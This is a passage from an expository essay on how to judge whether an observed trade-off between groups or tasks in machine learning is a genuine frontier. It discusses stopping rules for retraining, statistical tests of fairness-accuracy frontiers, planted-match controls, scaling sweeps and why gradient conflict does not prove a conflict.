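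The table shows the limits for δ = 0.05 when the smallest gap so far is 25 percentage points.

| Models trained | Average chance that the next is better | Upper limit on that chance | Upper limit on the expected gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 43.9% | 11.0 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 11.3% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.25 |

Since the gap cannot exceed 100 points, a firm that stops when the limit falls to 1 point will train at most 985 models, whatever the results. The objection that a search has no end therefore does not apply to this kind of search.

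### What happened after 60 models

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on each. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether people in Alabama had a job, and whether applicants in New York received a mortgage. The gap was the difference in the share of positive predictions between white people and everyone else.

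They treated each full dataset as the whole population so that they could measure the true gain from training another model. They drew a sample of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models on parts of it, and measured each model's gap in the full dataset. They repeated this 45 times for each combination of dataset and method. The gap often varied by about 20 percentage points between models of the same kind, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. Retraining alone could therefore narrow the gap considerably with little loss of accuracy.

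After about 60 models, the expected gain from one more was only hundredths of a percent for every combination. For several, it was already extremely small after fewer than ten. A firm can't observe these true gains, and the rule's upper limit on them can be far higher. Suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with an average of 30 points and a standard deviation of 2, roughly as they did for logistic regression on the mortgage data. The best of 60 models would then have a gap of about 25 points. One more model would narrow it by about 0.013 points on average, but the rule's upper limit on that expected gain would be about 2.9 points.

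A firm can lower the limit by making assumptions. For example, if better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the average improvement is at most half the current gap. Hays and colleagues also tried to estimate the average improvement from the models already trained, but the uncertainty in that estimate made the limits slightly worse.

Small gains can also add up. In the illustration, training 1,000 models instead of 60 would narrow the smallest gap by almost 2 more points. Hays and colleagues estimate that their models cost about $0.00004 each, so the extra 940 would cost about 4 cents. At that price, stopping at 60 would be hard to defend. A lender with millions of records would pay much more per model, and its models would probably vary less.

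The guarantee was also less reliable when the rule had to use measured gaps. With exact gaps, the upper limit was almost never too low. With gaps measured on a few test examples, it should have been too low in at most 5% of searches. This held for the mortgage data, but on the employment data the limit was too low in 16% to 38% of searches, depending on the method, and in up to 48% when the training also tried to reduce the gap.

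Hays and colleagues blame their set-up. The proof requires that luck plays at least as large a part in each new best result as in the previous one. They argue that this condition failed because they drew from a limited pool of models, and that it should usually hold in practice. Their formula for the condition reverses the inequality the proof needs, so their plots of the condition are hard to interpret. Until someone tests the rule in a more realistic setting, a firm can't assume that the rule's 95% guarantee is correct 95% of the time.

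### A guarantee for one procedure only

Even a correct guarantee applies only to the procedure that produced the models. In the four-group example, suppose a developer keeps retraining the model that has only a sex term and an age term, and applies the rule to the largest excess loss instead of the gap. The largest excess loss is always 1 for such models. After 985 models, the rule would correctly guarantee that one more is expected to reduce the largest excess loss by at most 0.01, since the actual reduction is zero. But adding the sex-by-age term would reduce the largest excess loss from 1 to 0.

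The rule allows the developer to use a broader procedure that chooses between architectures at random. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the missing term and always finds the perfect coefficients when it does. There is a 37% chance that all 985 runs leave the term out. If they do, the expected gain from another run is only 0.001, well within the guaranteed limit, even though the procedure can produce a perfect match. A small expected gain can therefore mean either that no improvement remains or that a large one is rare.

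The guarantee also requires the firm to fix the procedure in advance. Developers usually look at what failed and try something different, and Hays and colleagues leave that kind of search for future work. They present their rule as one part of a larger search. If the rule shows that more retraining isn't worthwhile, the firm can try other inputs, data or methods.

### Testing whether a model is on the frontier

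Another approach is to test whether a better model exists without searching for one. Liu and Molinari (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. Its null hypothesis, which stands unless the data contradict it, is that the firm's model is on the frontier. This means that no rule using the same inputs can reduce either group's error rate, or the difference between the two rates, without increasing another of these three quantities.

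On a graph with one group's error rate on each axis, the pairs of error rates that some rule can achieve form a convex region, because choosing at random between two rules can achieve any point on the line between them. The pairs that would improve on the current model form a second region. The model is on the frontier exactly when a straight line can separate the two regions. Liu and Molinari estimate both regions and reject the null hypothesis that the model is on the frontier if the regions overlap by more than sampling error can explain.

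In the earlier example of a lender who knows only how often people move, lending to everyone gives an error rate of 40% in both groups. Suppose the lender instead refuses a random 10% of applicants and lends to the rest, which raises the error rate to 42% in both groups. This model isn't on the frontier, so with enough data the test should reject the null hypothesis. Apart from a small chance of a false rejection, the lender would then know that a better rule exists. That rule might be more complex than the lender's current kind of model.

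If the test doesn't reject, there may be too little data. Suppose an analyst already knows that lending to everyone is better and compares the two rules directly on 200 people whose outcomes are known. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 23% of the time. With 2,000 people, this rises to 88%. Liu and Molinari's test has to estimate what all possible rules can achieve, so it can't be expected to do better than a direct comparison with the right one.

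The test also measures something different from an oracle-matching test. In this example, the lender's model can be improved, but no joint model matches both oracles, which have error rates of 30%. Rejection therefore doesn't show that a match exists.

Conversely, a model can be on this frontier while one group does worse than it needs to. In the earlier example, the best use of the test score gives error rates of 25% for the first group and 33% for the second. Suppose a model that takes group membership as an input makes extra errors on the first group until both rates are 33%. It is still on Liu and Molinari's frontier, because any other rule that is as equal is less accurate. Yet it has 8 points of avoidable excess loss on the first group.

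### What would it take to reverse the test?

A firm that wants to show that its model can't be improved needs the opposite null hypothesis, that a better model exists. It also needs to set a minimum size for the improvement, because no finite amount of data can rule out an arbitrarily small one. For example, the null hypothesis might be that some permitted rule would lower both groups' error rates by at least 1 percentage point. The firm could reject this if an upper confidence limit on the largest possible improvement were below 1 point. Medical researchers reverse the null hypothesis in the same way in non-inferiority trials.

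Finding that upper limit is the hard part because, like the earlier bounds over every decision rule, it depends on how well any permitted rule could predict. The firm therefore needs assumptions about people who aren't in the data. For instance, to dismiss a rule that just memorizes the observed outcomes, it must assume that similar people have similar chances of repaying.

Liu and Molinari make a strong assumption of this kind. The polynomial version of their method requires more smoothness as the number of inputs increases. With 20 inputs, the relationship between the inputs and the expected loss must be smooth enough to differentiate 30 times. They also assume that inputs vary continuously, and suggest adding a little random noise to those that don't, such as yes-or-no answers.

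Their paper already contains part of what a reversed test needs. They estimate the distance between a model and the fairest point on the frontier, and work out how this estimate varies in large samples. An upper confidence limit on the distance could show that a model is close to that point. To show that no match exists, developers would instead need to estimate the smallest value that any joint model can achieve for its largest excess loss. They could reject the hypothesis that a match exists if a lower confidence limit on this value were above ε.

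### How accurately can anyone estimate a frontier?

Liu and Molinari's results describe what happens as samples become very large. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies finite samples for a linear regression that serves two groups. Developers choose how much weight each group's squared error gets, and each choice corresponds to one point on the frontier. A model trained on a sample has a higher weighted loss than that point because its coefficients contain some error.

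Suppose there are 20 inputs, which follow the same normal distribution in both groups, and the developers already know how the inputs vary together. They give the groups equal weight and have data on 1,000 people from one group and 100 from the other. Fallah and colleagues' formula implies that the best method falls short by an average of 6.8% of the outcome's noise variance. With 550 people from each group, the average shortfall drops to 1.9%, although the total number of people is the same. No method can guarantee a smaller average shortfall for all possible coefficients.

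The developers usually also have to estimate how the inputs vary together, which adds an error that grows with the square of the difference between the two groups' true coefficients. The frontier is therefore hardest to estimate when the groups need very different models, which is also when using a single linear model is most likely to involve a real trade-off.

Sampling error can also look like a trade-off. Fallah and colleagues prove that, when the developers know how the inputs vary, a trained model can do better on one group than the ideal joint model for the same weights. The other group then always has a larger loss than it would under the ideal model. With large samples, the chance of this is close to one half for either group. Two models trained on different samples may therefore appear to favor different groups even though the developers gave the groups the same weights in both.

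Fallah and colleagues also give a confidence band for the whole frontier, so developers can choose the weights after seeing the estimated curve. For samples of n₁ and n₂ people, and relatively few inputs, the width of the band is proportional to

(log n₁)⁵/√n₁ + (log n₂)⁵/√n₂.

Because the two terms are added, more data from the larger group can't make up for a shortage in the smaller one. For very large samples the square roots dominate, and halving the band's width takes roughly four times as much data from both groups. But each term is about 500 for both a thousand people and a million, and higher in between. The formula shows how the error eventually shrinks, but developers with ordinary amounts of data would need a much tighter band to show that a particular model is close to the frontier.

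## Which experiments make a genuine frontier more likely?

When developers can't prove a lower bound or estimate the frontier closely enough, they can run experiments whose results should differ depending on whether the frontier is genuine. A result that is ten times as likely with a genuine frontier as without one multiplies the odds of a genuine frontier by ten. A failed search with a power of 0.9 is such a result, because the search would fail only one time in ten if a match existed. But developers first need a way to find out the search's power.

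### Planting a match

They can estimate it by running the search on a problem they know has a solution. They take a network with the joint model's architecture, fix its parameters, and replace every group's real labels with the network's outputs, so that the network is a match by construction. They then run the same search as before, without using those parameters, and see whether it finds this match or any other.

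If the search succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, each with a different planted network, its estimated power is 0.9. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. Someone who gave a genuine frontier a probability of 0.5 before the search failed on the real data should raise it to 0.91 if the power is 0.9, but only to 0.76 if the power is 0.68. If the search usually fails on the planted problems too, its failure on the real data is weak evidence, and the developers should improve the training first.

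The estimate is useful only if the planted problems are as hard as the real one. In the four-group example, the groups can be labeled positive or negative in 16 ways, and the search over coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 can reproduce 14 of them. If a developer picks planted labels at random from the 16, the search will succeed in 17 or 18 of 20 trials on average. But the real labels are one of the two patterns it can't reproduce, so its power on the real problem is zero.

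The developer could have noticed this by keeping only planted problems that resemble the real one. On the real labels, a model with just a sex term and an age term can't match the oracles. Only two of the 16 patterns share this property, and the search misses both, so it would have failed every remaining control.

A realistic control is harder to choose for neural networks. A network with random parameters may produce labels that are nearly constant, or so erratic that no training method could learn them. A trained network gives more realistic labels, but training has already found it, so planting only trained networks leaves out the matches that training can't reach, which are the ones the developers are worried about. The developers can at least check that specialists need about as much data on the planted problem as on the real one, and do about as badly on the other groups. They should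 also add noise to the planted labels until the oracles' losses are similar to those on the real problem.

Artificial data without a planted network doesn't provide this control. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a grid of colors from a description and to answer questions about such grids. Every question has one correct answer, so the highest possible score is known. Of seven training methods, the best averaged 99.9% on filling in grids but only 64.1% on the questions. Without a planted network, we can't tell whether a network of this size could do well on both tasks.

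### Making the model larger and smaller

If the joint model lacks capacity, its excess loss should shrink as the model grows and return when the model shrinks. Developers should compare each joint model with specialists of the same size, because a larger model will usually do better on everything, whether or not the groups compete. Excess loss that doesn't change with size points to another cause, such as missing inputs or a training method that fails at every size.

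*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied languages in this way, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It compared multilingual models with single-language models of the same size. The multilingual models had a higher loss on each language, and this penalty grew with the number of languages and shrank with model size. Part of the penalty arose because both kinds of model were trained on the same total amount of text, so a model for ten languages had only a tenth as much text in each language as its single-language counterpart.

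To separate these effects, Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the second term by about 16%, and a larger model can make up for this. The third term falls slightly because the languages help each other. According to the formula, a model can serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times the parameters and trains on 2.74 times as much text in total. Four separate models would need four times the parameters.

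This is what we would expect from a mild capacity limit. But the formula describes the models that training found, so the second term may shrink with N partly because larger models are easier to train. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It proves that the capacity of a model's internal representation space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. It nevertheless finds that quality declines in practice, by an amount that depends on the data, the computing power and the method of evaluation. (The proof concerns the structure of the space, and a model also has to store each language's words and facts.)

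*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which covers models that read text as images, avoids the problem of unequal data by fixing the data and computing power for each language. Adding languages lowered the results on all five benchmarks, and a larger model then beat all the smaller ones on every benchmark. But the larger model should be compared with an equally large model trained on fewer languages, which might have done better still.

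Sweeps can also give contradictory results. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, which score a chatbot's responses to guide its training. From each of six base models in two families, they trained a helpfulness specialist, a harmlessness specialist and a mixed model for both, with three runs of each. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models preferred the same response as people did.

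| Base model | Average of the two specialists | Mixed model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.47 | 64.42 | 6.05 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.52 | 68.54 | 3.98 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.14 | 73.17 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.73 | 64.89 | 4.84 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.68 | 68.17 | 3.51 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.59 | 64.67 | 5.92 |

(The average gives both specialists equal weight, but any other weighting would show the same pattern.)

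The SmolLM2 results look like a capacity limit. A larger model trained on the same data nearly closes the gap, which suggests that contradictory preferences in the data can't explain much of the smaller models' shortfall. In the GPT-2 family, however, the largest model has the largest shortfall. Its training probably went wrong. Its three mixed runs varied much more than those of any other base model, and even its helpfulness specialist did worse than the medium-sized model's. Tanwar and Atanasova used the same learning rate for every size, which may not have suited GPT-2 large. A sweep across model sizes is more informative if researchers tune the training separately for each one.

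### Does size add capacity or make training easier?

Reinforcement learning offers a way to separate these explanations, because some methods train two networks: the *actor*, which is the policy, and the *critic*, which estimates future rewards and which developers need only during training. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as opening a door, with hidden layers 1,024 units wide in both networks. Performance stayed about the same when they narrowed the actor's layers to 400 or 200 units, but dropped substantially when they narrowed the critic's instead.

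At a width of 200, the actor has about one twenty-sixth as many connections between its hidden layers. So a small policy could do the ten tasks about as well as a large one, but it needed a large critic to learn them. Someone who shrank both networks together would have seen performance fall and might have blamed the policy's capacity. McLean and colleagues also found that larger networks had more inactive neurons on the ten tasks, even though they succeeded more often. This suggests that the larger networks didn't need all their extra neurons for storage.

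Developers can train a joint model that is large enough to contain all the specialists and can switch between them. If it still falls short of the specialists, a lack of capacity can't be the reason. If it matches them, developers can distill it into a smaller model, as they could with a Prepend list, to check whether the smaller model's original training was at fault. If distillation fails, a capacity limit becomes somewhat more likely.

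Some researchers look for competition inside the network instead. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that predict how people in a crowd will move and plan a robot's path between them. They fine-tuned a network separately for each task and marked the half of its parameters that changed the most. In a network with 0.87 million parameters, 42.6% of those marked for at least one task were marked for both, compared with 36.9% in a network with 7.04 million. They conclude that a larger network doesn't meaningfully reduce the overlap.

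However, two halves chosen at random would overlap by 33.3% on this measure, because a quarter of all parameters would be in both halves and three-quarters in at least one. The overlap beyond chance therefore fell by more than half, from 9.2 percentage points to 3.6.

Seo and colleagues also showed that overlap can do harm. In models that they trained separately and then merged, increasing overlap from 0% to 30% raised the average error from 0.423 to 0.482 for planning and from 0.590 to 0.649 for prediction. With a different training method, a network of the same size reached an error of 0.364 for planning, better than the planning specialist's 0.397, and 0.510 for prediction, slightly worse than the prediction specialist's 0.497. So the original overlap was not evidence of a genuine frontier at any tolerance above 3%.

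The same caution applies to Tanwar and Atanasova's study of individual neurons. They found that about half of the neurons most important for helpfulness were also important for harmlessness. When they copied these neurons' activity from each of the two specialists into the mixed model, the two sets of activity tended to have opposite effects on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. That may be true of these networks, but other settings of the same architecture might divide the neurons differently.

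### Adding the group label

If the trade-off arises because the inputs don't reveal who belongs to which group, it should disappear when developers give the joint model the group label. If it remains, they should look for the cause in the model's architecture, size, loss or training. McLean and colleagues, for instance, included a task label in every input, so missing information about the task can't explain why their smaller critics did worse.

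Developers can make a sharper prediction by giving the model a label that is sometimes wrong. In the example of two hospitals that record the same blood test in opposite ways, a model without a hospital label has an error rate of 50% or more at one hospital or both. If the label is right 80% of the time at each hospital, the lowest error rate the model can achieve at both is 20%, and if the label is always right, it is zero. A defect in training would be unlikely to produce exactly this pattern.

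An improvement can be misleading if the developers also change something else, such as adding parameters to process the labels. They can check this by training another model with the labels shuffled at random. If the shuffled labels help just as much, the improvement didn't come from the information in the labels.

A lack of improvement can also mislead. In the disc example, a linear model that uses the label only to shift its boundary can't rotate the boundary, so the label doesn't help even though a richer model would match both oracles. A trained model may also ignore a single extra input among thousands. Developers can test for this by changing an example's label and checking whether the model's output changes.

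The label may also be redundant because the other inputs already reveal the group. To find out, developers can train a classifier to predict the group from those inputs. If it is nearly always right for every group, the missing label can explain only a very small shortfall.

### Changing the weights on the groups

Developers usually train a joint model to minimize a weighted sum of losses, such as w·L_A + (1 − w)·L_B. When they change w slightly and retrain, any small drop in group A's loss should raise group B's loss by about w/(1 − w) times as much. With w = 0.75, for example, lowering A's loss by 0.01 raises B's by about 0.03. If the frontier is genuine and smooth, good training methods should all reach the same curve and show the same ratio. If the trade-off comes from a defect in one method, another method may find a model that is better for both groups.

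A steady trade-off between groups under one method is weak evidence of a genuine frontier, because the same pattern can occur among poor local minima. In Wang and colleagues' example with two prompts, changing the weights raised accuracy on one prompt and lowered it on the other by the same amount, even though the model class contained a model that was perfect on both.

Seo and colleagues report a more realistic case. They varied the share of parameters that training could change for each task. They also tried PCGrad and CAGrad, two standard methods for adjusting conflicting gradients.

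| Method | Planning error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for planning, 10% for prediction | 0.490 | 0.578 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.435 | 0.572 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.404 | 0.595 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.398 | 0.597 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.390 | 0.605 |
| PCGrad | 0.400 | 0.673 |
| CAGrad | 0.386 | 0.680 |
| 50% and 50%, then joint training of unused parameters | 0.364 | 0.510 |

The model in the last row is better at both planning and prediction than every other model in the table, so the trade-offs among the other models are not a frontier, though they can easily look like one. From the second row to the fifth, prediction gets worse each time planning improves. CAGrad is also better than PCGrad at planning and worse at prediction. Seo and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a second dataset when they varied the parameter shares.

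Different methods can produce the same frontier because they share a defect. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that existing ways of balancing safety and helpfulness move along one fixed frontier because the prompts limit which rewards a response can earn. Rewriting prompts to involve several objectives raised the overall reward by 4.6% on average. If earlier methods all used the original prompts, their similar results were only weak evidence that the trade-off was unavoidable.

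Results for the same pair of objectives differ between methods. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes training a model separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then adding both sets of parameter changes to one model. The trade-off was small, whereas most of Tanwar and Atanasova's jointly trained reward models fell well short of their specialists. The two studies used different kinds of model, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither shows how helpfulness and harmlessness trade off in general.

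Measuring the conflict without training a joint model also helps. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports that concision and helpfulness favored different responses in 77.4% of response pairs, and that changing their weights produced a clear trade-off. For three other pairs of objectives, the scores were strongly correlated, yet training made the second objective worse at every weight. If the objectives really conflicted, the second should at least improve when it gets most of the weight, so a defect seems more likely in those three cases.

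*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses a similar measure on responses from a model that had been optimized for neither objective. The two objectives systematically disagreed in dialogue, while in summarization they agreed on about half of the pairs, as unrelated objectives would. But these measurements depend on the responses that one model typically produces, and two objectives can disagree about most responses and still give their highest score to the same rare one.

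### Why conflicting gradients don't prove a conflict

A group's *gradient* shows how its loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. Researchers often compare two groups' gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When it is negative, a small step down one group's gradient increases the other group's loss. Researchers call this *gradient conflict*.

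But a match can exist even when gradients conflict throughout training. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the groups' losses are (x − 2y)² and (2x − y)². Both losses are zero at x = y = 0, so that setting is a match. If training starts at x = y = 1, with equal weights and small steps, x and y fall together towards zero, and both losses fall with them. The cosine similarity between the groups' gradients is −0.8 throughout.

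Gradients can also agree when no match exists. In the earlier example with losses of t² and (t − 2)², lowering t from 5 reduces both groups' losses, so the cosine similarity of their gradients is 1. It changes to −1 only once t is between 0 and 2. Once training on two groups has fully converged, their weighted gradients cancel, so they are either both zero or exactly opposed. This is true at both a genuine frontier and a poor local minimum, so gradient conflict at the end of training can't distinguish them.

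Jiang and colleagues tested whether gradient conflict predicts the final result by training 63 networks with different methods, data mixtures and random seeds. Conflict about a quarter of the way through training correlated only weakly with final average accuracy (−0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero). In one part of the network the correlation was −0.36, so conflict may have carried some information. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more in size.

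Another experiment removed the conflict between task gradients by adjusting one task's gradient at every step. This changed average accuracy by 0.002, much less than the variation between seeds. However, the measured conflict was only 0.005 to begin with, so the experiment shows little about tasks with strongly opposed gradients.

The amount of conflict also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports much less interference between tasks' gradients in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) describes a case where gradients became better aligned without a corresponding gain in performance.

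A model can get much worse for one group even when the groups' gradients barely conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a joint model predicted the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys. As the number of resistivity examples rose from 5,000 to 52,388, the model went from explaining 87% of the variation in hardness to 67%. The cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients was close to zero. Data imbalance was a more likely cause of the drop than conflict between the tasks, and developers could correct the imbalance.

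Gradients are more informative about how tasks are related. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), making a second task contradict the first more strongly led to more opposed gradients and more forgetting of the first task. But the paper calls gradient overlap a "local diagnostic" because it depends on where in training it is measured. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) adds that the comparison works only if both gradients come from the same examples. Separate patient groups share no examples, so low similarity between their gradients may only mean that the patients are different.

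A reliable measure of how tasks are related can still be misread. Khan proves that, in a simple linear model at the start of training, the cosine similarity of suitably scaled gradients has the same sign as the correlation between the tasks' labels. If one task is to decide whether a photo was taken indoors and the other is to decide whether it was taken outdoors, the labels are always opposite, and so are the gradients. But the tasks don't compete for capacity, because one bit of information is enough for both.
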